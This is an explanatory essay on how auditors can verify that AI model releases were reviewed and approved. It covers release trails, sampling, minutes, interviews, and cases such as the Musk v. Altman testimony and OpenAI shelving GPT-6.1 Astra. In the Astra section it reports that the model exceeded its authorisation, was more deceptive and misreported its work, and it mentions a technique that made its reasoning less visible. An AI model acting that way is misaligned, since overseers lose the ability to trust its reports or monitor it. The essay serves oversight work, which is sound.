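
A release is easier to trace than a compute budget because it concerns one model and, in the simplest case, happens at a single moment, when outsiders can first use that model. An auditor can start from a customer request that the model answered and work back to whoever allowed customers to use the model.

### From checkpoint to customer

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on Monday 1 June and releases it on Thursday 18 June. Training ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, and every later step should leave a record.

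| Step | Record | Time in the example | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Checkpoint and its digital fingerprint | 1 June | Whether customers later used this copy |
| Staff test the model | Evaluation results and logs of the test runs | 3 to 12 June | Which copy they tested, and with which safeguards |
| Staff write a risk report | The document and its version history | 15 June, 10 am | Whether early drafts contain bad results that the final version omits |
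| A committee meets | Agenda, papers, attendance list, minutes | 16 June, 2 pm | Who attended, and which version of the report they had |
| Someone approves the release | Decision record, stating who decided, when and on what evidence | 17 June, 5.40 pm | Whether that person had the authority, and on what conditions they approved |
| An engineer opens access | Change in the permission system | 18 June, 9 am | Whose account made the change, and which approval it cites |
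| The model answers an outside user | Serving log | 18 June, 9.02 am | Whether the model and safeguards match the approval |

Developers often change a model between testing and release. Engineers may train it a little further to fix a fault, or compress it so it needs fewer processors. Either change gives the weights a new fingerprint, even if the model behaves almost identically. The auditor therefore needs a record linking the copy customers use to the copy staff tested, along with the developer's reasons for thinking the test results still apply. If engineers did the extra training after 16 June, the committee considered an earlier version that customers never used.

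Matching weights also don't prove that a developer deployed the system it approved. A committee may approve a model on condition that a filter blocks questions about making weapons. If engineers launch the model with the filter off, they have released a system nobody approved, even though the fingerprint of its weights matches.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of this trail from announcements. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, ran further evaluations, found on 1 September that it had reached that level, and released the model later that month. This is the order one would hope for, but these are mostly publication dates. An auditor would still need the dates of the tests and of the decision to release.

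### Did approval come before access?

In the example, approval preceded access by 15 hours and 20 minutes, so the release passes the test of order. The auditor should use the creation time that the system recorded for the entry, because people can type any date into a form. Time zones also cause mistakes. An approval at 5.40 pm on 17 June in San Francisco came ten minutes after an access change that a London office logged at 1.30 am on 18 June, although the dates suggest the opposite.

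Late paperwork can look just like late approval. Suppose an executive approves a Thursday morning release by message on Wednesday evening, and an assistant fills in the form on Friday. An auditor who saw only the form would report that the release went ahead without approval, but the message shows that only the record was late. If nobody can produce that message or anything else from before the release, the developer has no evidence that the approval came in time.

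The auditor should check any conditions on the approval in the same way. If the approval required a working filter, the auditor compares the time when engineers switched it on with the time of the first outside request. To identify that request, the auditor should exclude requests from the developer's own staff, who will usually try the public service before launch. The list of staff accounts should come from the personnel system, not from the team that launched the model.

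### Is the list of releases complete?

An auditor who starts from the approvals file can find releases that were approved late, but not releases that skipped review, because those have no entry. If the file for one year lists 40 releases, all approved before access began, it would look the same whether the developer made only those 40 releases or made 45 and reviewed 40.

The auditor has to compile the list of deployments from the serving and permission logs. It should include every combination of weights, safeguards and audience used to answer a request from anyone outside the team that built and tested the model. The auditor then looks for an approval that matches each combination. Suppose there are 46 combinations, and 40 have matching approvals. Four others are compressed copies of approved models, with records linking them to the originals. Another is an older approved model that engineers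 restored for a weekend after a fault. The last, a preview for one large customer, has no approval at all.

The preview was a bypass only if the developer's rules covered previews. Someone may have decided that they didn't, and the auditor should ask for that decision too. Exemptions should be listed separately, with who made each one and why.

A model running on another company's machines will not appear in the developer's serving logs, so the auditor also needs a list of every transfer of weights out of the developer's storage and may have to ask the recipients how they used the weights.

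### Did the review change anything?

An auditor can measure the reviewers' influence by comparing the launch plan from the day before they received their papers with the plan the company carried out. Suppose that, of 40 proposed releases, the reviewers left 28 unchanged, added a safeguard to eight, delayed three and stopped one. They affected 30% of the releases, though their 97.5% approval rate alone would make the review look like a formality.

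Some of those changes may be trivial, such as a committee's request for a clearer sentence in the user guide, so it helps to ask how much each one hindered the people who wanted to launch. A week's delay to a launch the company had already advertised is much better evidence of control than a wording change. Delays also have other causes, such as a shortage of processors, so the auditor needs to find out who asked for the new date.

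As with refused compute requests, a year without changes may only mean that product teams have learned what reviewers object to, and early drafts of their proposals may show this. But if the two sides never disagreed over any of the 40 releases, the records can't show whose decision would have stood.

### Could the reviewers have read the evidence?

In the example, the committee received the risk report at 10 am on Monday and met at 2 pm on Tuesday. That gave members 28 hours, about 13 of them working hours. If the report is 180 pages long, reading it carefully at three minutes a page takes nine hours. A member could have read it, but only by dropping most other work. If the report had arrived an hour before the meeting, a member reading at that pace could have finished only about 20 pages.

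Failing this test is strong evidence that the reviewers relied on a summary or on trust, but passing it shows only that they had the opportunity to read the report. The document system may record who opened the report and when, but people can open a file without reading it or read a printed copy without opening the file. Reviewers who have had weekly briefings since the tests began may need to read only the last few pages.

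The auditor should also check when each test finished. If the results on biological weapons came in on 17 June, the committee could not have read them before its meeting. Whoever gave the final approval that evening might have seen them, and would then have had better evidence than the committee whose advice the approval cites.

### How many releases to check

A clean sample proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose an auditor picks 60 decisions at random from a very long list and finds that all of them went through review. If 5% of the decisions on the list had skipped it, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be about 4.6%, against 28% for the sample of 25 model updates in the earlier example. The auditor can therefore say, with roughly 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 5%. (Solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05 gives a limit of 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean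 decisions gives nearly the same answer.)

At a developer that grants 3,000 internal permissions a year, this result means that up to about 150 grants could still have gone unreviewed. Checking 300 grants with the same result would lower the limit to 1%, or 30 grants. If one of the original 60 had no approval, the limit would rise to nearly 8%.

The list of major releases is short, and sampling from it works badly. If one of 40 releases bypassed review, a random sample of 10 has only a 25% chance of including it. Checking 20 raises the chance to 50%. Reaching 95% requires checking 38, so the auditor may as well check all 40.

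An auditor who can't check all 40 releases should choose the ones most likely to have gone wrong, such as those that executives brought forward or where access followed approval within hours. Suppose there are eight of these, with a 75% chance that the bypass is among them. Eight releases picked at random would include it only 20% of the time. However, the auditor can't use the result to estimate anything about the other 32.

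Since a single unreviewed release could do serious harm, it makes sense to check every new model, every first handover to a partner and every wide internal deployment, and to sample only routine updates and permissions. The workload is limited because software can compare approval and access times for every release in minutes, so people need to read the files only for the tests of time and influence.

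### Musk v. Altman: GPT-4 in India

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024 over its shift from charity to profit. The trial, before a federal jury in Oakland in spring 2026, produced testimony about two releases. The allegations and evidence differ for each release, but the two are easily merged into one story in which OpenAI skipped its Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

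| | GPT-4 in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the model available? | Microsoft, through Bing | OpenAI |
| What is the allegation? | The test began before the DSB had evaluated the model | Altman wrongly claimed that lawyers had exempted the model from DSB review |
| Did the DSB review it? | Not before the test began | Yes, according to Mira Murati |
| What would settle it? | The DSB's decision and Bing's first request in India, with their times | The lawyers' written advice, and the times of the DSB's decision and first outside access |

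TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified about the deployment. She thought the model posed little risk and objected mainly to the precedent. TechCrunch lists the deployment among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

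On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handles safety better than Musk's xAI. That may have helped OpenAI with the jury, but it doesn't bear on whether the DSB had evaluated the model in time.

If the account is right, the deployment fails the test of order, but it's still unclear who was at fault. Microsoft may have gone ahead without telling OpenAI, or someone at OpenAI may have agreed to the test without informing the DSB. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft may also have allowed such tests without the DSB's approval, in which case the rules had a gap. The contract and the messages between the two companies before the launch would distinguish these cases. OpenAI's approvals file probably wouldn't, and its serving logs might not either if Microsoft ran the model on its own machines.

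### Musk v. Altman: GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 May the court played a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she replied "No."

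Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as confirming that Kwon's and Altman's statements "were not the same thing". She also testified that the model did go through the DSB. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the *New Yorker* with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. All three accounts of her testimony draw on The Verge, so they count as one report.

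The next day, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's team was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profit governance. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was responding to allegations that Molo still had to prove, so his answer is not evidence that they are true.

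Molo's version conflicts with Murati's on whether the DSB carried out a review. If Murati is right, and both were talking about the same model, the DSB did review it. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the release, which the dates would show. Otherwise, the remaining allegation is that Altman made a false claim that might have led to the review being skipped if Murati had believed it.

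The false claim may also have an innocent explanation. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have told Altman something preliminary and then changed his mind. Murati was describing her own understanding, and "not the same thing" could mean that the two accounts only partly disagreed. A written exemption signed by a lawyer would have made her check unnecessary. Her evidence is better than a general impression that Altman was unreliable, because she checked with the person who had supposedly granted the exemption.

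Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman told the jury he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. When Molo asked if he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither article includes an answer from him about the DSB. OpenAI responded to the whole case by saying that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

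Murati now runs an AI company, so she has some interest in the matter. But she called her criticism "completely management related", and according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Press accounts of her deposition disagree in places. Khaleej Times quotes her as saying Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg attributes the chaos to Musk. Khaleej Times' version seems more likely because Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, but anyone relying on her testimony should read the deposition itself.

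Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint is about the board of directors, not the DSB. The release would count as a bypass only if OpenAI's rules at the time required consulting the directors first.

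The lawyers were due to make closing arguments on 14 May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The central question was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, so a verdict for either side would not establish whether the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo in time or who allowed the test in India.

### Releases without a single moment of decision

Testing whether approval came before access requires identifying when each occurred. When a partner releases the model, there are at least two points of access, first when the developer hands it over and later when the partner offers it to customers. Murati testified that Microsoft had 6 to 12 months in which it alone could commercialise OpenAI's technology, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*. Such an arrangement gives a partner good commercial reasons to release the model early, and a developer that reviews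 the model only before its own launch may do so months too late.

An auditor should treat the handover of a model to a partner as the deployment unless the developer can still prevent the partner from launching it. A contract can require the developer's consent, but a partner in a hurry can ignore it. It is safer if the developer keeps the model on its own servers or holds a key the partner needs to switch it on, because the auditor can then check the developer's permission log to see when the developer gave up control and through whose account.

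Internal deployment usually spreads through a company gradually. A model might be open to 12 researchers in March, 60 testers in April and 900 engineers in May, and by June it might be writing code overnight with nobody watching. None of these changes looks like a launch. It may be best to treat deployment as starting the first time anyone uses the model for work other than testing it. OpenAI's description of its own stages suggests a similar threshold. It says it contains models in sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff deploy them internally. Letting a model work outside its sandbox for the first time would then require approval.

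Stix and colleagues propose rules that would leave better records. A developer would grant access in tiers according to need, and write a system card (a summary of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) before internal use as well as before release. An oversight board would supervise the decisions, and a separate team would enforce the access rules, partly through technical monitoring. Stix and colleagues also note that AI systems can have access to an internal model. An auditor's list of users therefore has to include software accounts, or it would miss an automated research system that sends the new model a million requests a day.

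In a gradual rollout, engineers offer a new model to 1% of users, then perhaps 5%, 25% and everyone. For a service with 100 million users, the first step reaches a million people, so approval should come before it. Later steps need their own approval if the reviewers approved only the first step, with a promise to look at the results before going further, but not if they approved the whole schedule.

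Software often makes the later increases in a rollout automatically unless some measure, such as the number of crashes, crosses a limit. Whoever chose the measure and the limit has made most of the decision in advance, as with a scheduler's priority rules. If the rollout goes from 1% to 100% in six hours and the report on harmful answers arrives once a day, nobody could have used that report to stop it. The auditor can establish this from the schedule and the report's timestamps, without asking anyone what they intended.

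### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reports its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

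This is much better evidence of influence than an approval would be. OpenAI had a launch date and planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but it abandoned the date and the plan on the eve of its developer conference. Jain also described a trade-off in which the new model did better than earlier ones on "laziness", meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it.

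However, customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the people responsible for the product might have shelved it without pressure from safety staff. OpenAI was also under heavy public criticism at the time over earlier incidents with its agents. The stop shows that bad test results can halt a release at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that safety reviewers can halt one against the wishes of the people selling it.

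Jain explained the decision, but neither Jain's statement nor CBS News's report identifies who made it. In Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the word for it is "seemingly unilateral", by which Jackson means that OpenAI acted without any outside authority. He credits the company for the decision and argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Within OpenAI, several people or bodies could have done so, and each would have left different records:

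- If Jain's team stopped the release, there should be a finding from the team that blocked it before any executive had ruled on it, and a rule that gave the team this power.
- If the Safety Advisory Group advised against release and Altman accepted the advice, the group's written recommendation should predate his decision.
- If Altman or a product executive decided first, the earliest instruction to cancel the launch should come from that person, with any recommendation from the advisers dated later.
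- If the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release, its minutes should contain the decision, and management should have received notice of it.

The most useful document is probably the earliest one that proposes a delay. An auditor can then check who replied, who argued for keeping the October date, and who made the final decision. The launch plan's history would show when someone removed the date, and the serving team's records would show when someone released the processors reserved for the launch. If the processors were released a week before the advisers met, the advisers' recommendation did not stop the launch. If everyone agreed from the start, the records will show a sensible decision but not who would have prevailed in a dispute.

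A developer can shelve a model's release and still use the model internally. OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Jain said that development should be safe inside the company too, but described the "extremely high bar" as applying when OpenAI ships a model to users. An auditor should check the internal permission logs for October to see who could still use the model and for what, and compare its weights with those of OpenAI's later releases. It is acceptable for a later model to be GPT-6.1 Astra with further training, as long as its reviewers had new test results on the faults that stopped the original.

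## What minutes, messages and interviews can prove

Logs can show when an engineer opened access to a model, but rarely who wanted it opened or whether anyone objected. To find that out, an auditor needs what people wrote to each other and what they remember. The company or its staff initially hold nearly all of this evidence, and some staff knew as they wrote that outsiders might one day read it.

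| Source | What it can show | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | Who attended and what they resolved | The secretary who drafts them and the directors who approve them | Stock phrases can stand in for a discussion that never happened |
| Committee papers | What members could have known | Whoever prepared the papers | The archive may hold a later version than the one members read |
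| Chat and email | Who proposed, pressed or objected, and when | The employer, except on personal phones | A joke or a target can look like a decision |
| Calendars | Who met before the formal meeting | Each employee and the system's administrators | An invitation does not prove attendance or subject |
| Interviews | Reasons, pressure and unwritten habits | The person answering, sometimes with a company lawyer present | People remember events in the light of how they turned out |
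| Staff surveys | How many people share an experience | Whoever writes the questions and reports the answers | Wording and small numbers can produce the result |
| Whistleblower reports | Matters missing from the official file | The person reporting and whoever receives the report | One person may have seen only part of what happened |
| Court disclosure | Private messages and sworn testimony | The parties and the judge | Lawyers pick out what helps their side |

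### Minutes and committee papers

Someone usually writes up board minutes in the days after a meeting, and the directors approve them at the next one, so several people can change the wording. An auditor should therefore ask for the note-taker's own notes and any recording. In the Jersey tax case, the tribunal gave an administrator's handwritten notes more weight than the typed minutes. Many companies destroy such notes once the directors approve the minutes. This is normal if the company has always done it, but looks suspicious if it started the month before a disputed release.

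Omissions in minutes are hard to interpret, because some secretaries leave out who objected so that directors will speak freely. The auditor can compare how the same secretary wrote up other subjects. If an office lease gets two pages of questions and answers and the release of a new model gets one line, the directors probably didn't discuss the release much.

Committee papers show what the members could have known and which options they were given. If a paper offers only a choice between launching on 18 June and on 25 June, whoever wrote it has already ruled out not launching, even if the committee then debates the two dates for an hour. The auditor should take the papers from the email that delivered them to members.

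### What shareholders and courts can obtain

Delaware, where OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both incorporated, has spent years working out how much weight to give a company's formal minutes relative to its informal messages. Under Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law, a shareholder with a "proper purpose", such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can inspect a company's books and records, often before deciding whether to sue.

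Delaware's Section 220 used to leave "books and records" undefined. Courts at first let shareholders see little beyond minutes and board papers, but gradually added emails and texts, some many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). Under KT4 Partners v. Palantir (2019), which the law firm Perkins Coie (2025) cites, shareholders could see emails if the board-level documents were not enough for their purpose. A board that did its business by email therefore could not withhold those emails on the grounds that it had already handed over its thin minutes.

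On 25 March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect a company's "books and records" to a list of formal documents. The list includes the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, the materials for those meetings, and the previous three years of shareholder minutes and general communications to shareholders (Mayer Brown, 2025). Informal email is "noticeably absent", according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

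A court can now order a company to produce anything else in only two circumstances, according to Goodwin (2025). The first is that the company doesn't have the minutes or other formal records it should have. The second is that the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and provides "clear and convincing evidence", which Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments* calls a high bar. Shareholders have generally met it by pointing to gaps or serious inconsistencies in the board's documents. Kennedys' *Books and records disputes in Delaware will look a little different now* treats how shareholders will show such a need as an open question.

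The change rewards companies for keeping thorough board records, which should help auditors too. But it also rewards them for making those records look complete, because minutes without visible gaps help a company withhold its emails from shareholders. A shareholder who saw only the typed minutes of the Jersey meeting would have read that the directors had considered the deal.

The Delaware list doesn't cover the people who make most decisions about AI. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of staff, so its recommendations would presumably be on the list only if they went to the board. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so its minutes are probably the Foundation's records rather than those of the company that investors own shares in. Changes to a team's processor quota are even less likely to be covered. An auditor negotiating access should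 ask for much more than a Delaware shareholder can get.

Each side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant messages and sworn testimony from the other, which is how Murati's account of the Deployment Safety Board became public. But which messages come out depends on which disputes reach court, and a company can contest each demand. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the missing documents would help the state or OpenAI.

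### Messages and calendars

Messages are often better evidence of timing than minutes because people write them while a matter is still open. Suppose that, before the hypothetical release of 18 June, which a committee considered on 16 June, a product manager wrote on 2 June that "we're going on the 18th". The date may have been fixed two weeks before the committee met, or it may have been a target that everyone expected to slip. Colleagues' next actions help to show which. If marketing staff paid for advertising on 3 June and infrastructure staff reserved processors on 4 June, they were treating the date as settled.

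One message proves little about how a company usually makes release decisions, but an auditor can compare messages with meeting dates across many releases. Suppose the auditor finds the earliest message that treats each of 40 launches as certain. In 34 cases, the message was sent after an unminuted Monday product meeting and before the review committee met. The company probably makes most of its release decisions at the Monday meetings. The other six cases deserve a closer look, because the committee may have changed something in them.

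Calendars can reveal a meeting even if nobody took notes. For example, an entry might show that the chief executive spent half an hour with the head of product the evening before an approval. It won't show what they discussed, but the auditor can ask each of them.

Searching messages by keyword takes little work but misses a lot. If a company's lawyers search for "release" and "safety review" while the staff called the model by a code name and the launch "the big day", the search will return almost nothing. Reading whole conversations between chosen people over chosen dates is safer, but it still misses phone calls, personal apps and messages set to disappear.

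### Reconstructing one decision by interview

If an auditor asks how a company approves releases, staff will tend to describe the official procedure, sometimes word for word. It works better to ask several people about one named decision they all took part in.

The auditor first builds a timeline from the logs and messages, then picks people by what they were in a position to see. For the release of 18 June, that might be the product manager, a tester, a committee member, the executive who gave the approval and the engineer who opened access. The auditor interviews each of them alone, if possible on the same day, so that they have little time to compare accounts. The questions go from open to specific:

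1. How did this model come to be released on 18 June? (The auditor lets the person tell the whole story before showing any documents, because people tend to fit their memories to a document.)
2. When did you first hear that date, and from whom?
3. What did you see or hear yourself, and what did someone tell you?
4. Who could have stopped the release on 16 June? Who could have stopped it on 2 June?
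5. If you had objected, whom would you have told, and what do you think would have happened?
6. Which documents or other people would help me check this?

The fourth question is often the most useful. If five people name five different executives, they aren't following the company's formal rule. If they all name the head of product, who has no role in the published procedure, the auditor has a strong lead on who holds real authority.

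Accounts will conflict. Suppose the product manager says that the committee was free to refuse on 16 June, the tester says that the launch was fixed by 4 June, and the committee member says that nobody mentioned a fixed date. All three could be honest. The product team may have made commitments without the committee's knowledge, so the committee would believe it was free to refuse even though the launch had become very expensive to stop.

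It helps to break each account into separate claims and note who saw each event. The tester may be repeating what his manager told him, in which case the auditor should interview the manager. The auditor can check claims about dates against the messages and the advertising contract, then ask each person to explain any remaining conflicts. If the accounts still conflict, the auditor should report both, with the evidence for each, rather than side with the majority.

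Counting witnesses can mislead because they may share a source. Suppose that when the committee made the decision, people say so 90% of the time, and when it did not, they still say so 30% of the time, since some of them assume that the official procedure applied. One such account triples the odds that the committee decided, so an auditor who began at even odds would move to 75%. Three independent accounts multiply the odds by 27, which takes the auditor to about 96%. But if all three people are repeating what a company lawyer told them at a briefing the day before, their accounts count as one, and the auditor should stay at 75%. Asking all the witnesses how they prepared can reveal a shared source.

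### What a survey of 16 people could not show

A survey reaches more people than an auditor can interview, and some staff will answer more frankly on a form. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publicly criticized a survey that Anthropic had relied on in a report about its own risks. The survey was about a model's abilities, but the same faults would matter just as much in a survey about who makes decisions.

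Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The model had outgrown most of the company's automated tests, so the answers became the main support for a claim that it could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems:

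- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to tick the same box.
- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher danger level in or out. The table containing the key question was headed with abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards agreeing.
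- Five people gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and so, in METR's summary, counted a missing response as a negative one.

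METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, having run randomised trials on the subject. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

Selective follow-up is perhaps the easiest mistake to repeat. If an auditor asks only the worried respondents whether they are sure, some will change their answers, while the others won't be asked to reconsider, so the result can move in only one direction. Following up with a random sample of each group would avoid this.

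A group of 16 can also easily miss something that few staff know, just as a small sample of releases can miss a bypass, so an auditor should send the question to everyone who worked on a release. The question should be about a specific event. The auditor can check answers to "When did a safety reviewer last change a launch you worked on, and what changed?" against the launch plans, whereas answers to "Do safety reviewers have real influence here?" mostly reflect loyalty or mood.

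### Warnings and the dismissals at OpenAI

A whistleblower's report is most useful for identifying what is missing from the written record. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI, complaining that its written reply to an earlier letter had left out reported warnings from two employees. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter cites a *New York Times* report that the employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

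If the report is right, the exchange shows that someone raised the problem and that the launch schedule took priority. But several people have relayed the story, and the omission would be misleading only if the earlier letter had asked about something the warnings were relevant to. The original messages, with their dates and recipients, would resolve most of these doubts.

The same letter concerned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

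The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help examine the logs of the breach. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

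OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told the *Journal* that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not published its evidence.

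All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a safety proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

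An outsider can't judge between these accounts without the policy, the investigators' findings and the messages, some of which no longer exist. The disappearing messages hurt the researchers' case as well as OpenAI's, because any that would have cleared the researchers are gone too. A written explanation on 1 October would also have helped, since it would have recorded the company's reason before the public argument began.

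Korbak says former colleagues have told the three dismissed researchers that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI says it encourages highly critical debate. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, staff could become more cautious, because they can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe until they know what their colleagues did wrong. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on this, which would protect confidential designs as well as staff.

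An auditor working at OpenAI now should keep track of interview refusals. If 18 of 20 people agreed to an interview in the spring and only nine of 20 agreed in November, something has probably changed, though heavier workloads could explain part of it. When fewer people agree to interviews, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A confidential channel would help, but companies do not always provide one. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that the inquiry into Altman's brief removal in 2023 gave staff no way to share information confidentially.

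### Records made before the decision takes effect

Interviews and old messages are attempts to recover something the company could have written down at the time. In October 2026 Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed that developers record each consequential decision before anyone acts on it. The record has five stages. For the release of 18 June, they might look like this:

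1. *Who supplied the evidence.* The head of testing sent version 4 of the risk report on 15 June.
2. *Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said.* A biologist on the testing team wrote on 16 June that her results would not be ready until the next day, and asked for a week's delay.
3. *Who decided.* A named vice-president approved the release on 17 June at 5.40 pm, after reading the biologist's results, and explained in writing why she had refused the delay.
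4. *Whether anyone could still stop and undo it.* The company could close access within ten minutes, but could not take back answers that users had already received.
5. *What happened afterwards.* Staff add this later, on a date fixed in advance.

The second stage is the hardest to reconstruct afterwards and the easiest to fake. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company may log a real objection only after the decision, which would show that someone heard it but not that it could have changed the decision. They want a challenger whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. The public would see a summary, and an independent supervisor would see the whole record, including the challengers' names.

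They also want the record to cover earlier choices that made a release inevitable, such as which tests the company ran. Compute allocation fits that description well. An entry for the January plan described earlier would name the person who gave the testers a small share of compute, and anyone who had warned that this would leave the August committee with few results.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also use their paper's title as a test. They ask who inside a company can stop a model's training or deployment, rather than just recommend a stop or request a delay, and who is accountable for approving it. An acceptable answer includes a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has done neither can say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues find the number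 of decisions changed after a challenge most informative, because a company that responds to challenges early will seldom need to stop anything.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra would pass only part of this test, because the company stopped a release but has not named the person who stopped it. The Safety Advisory Group would fail because its formal power over a release is only to make recommendations.

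The paper reports no trial of this proposal at an AI developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the theories they draw on do not show that it would work, and disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. A named person can also be a front for someone else, as the directors in the Australian tax case were. The record makes acting as a front riskier for the person who signs it, but an auditor would still have to compare the record with the messages.

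### Making later edits detectable

A record made before a decision is useful only if nobody can change it afterwards without being detected. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the full record to an outside supervisor. A company without such a supervisor can use a hash chain, which lets outsiders detect changes without reading the records.

A hash function, H, turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single comma produces a different one, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. The company numbers its records and calculates a hash for each, using the previous hash as part of the input:

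h(t) = H(h(t−1), record t)

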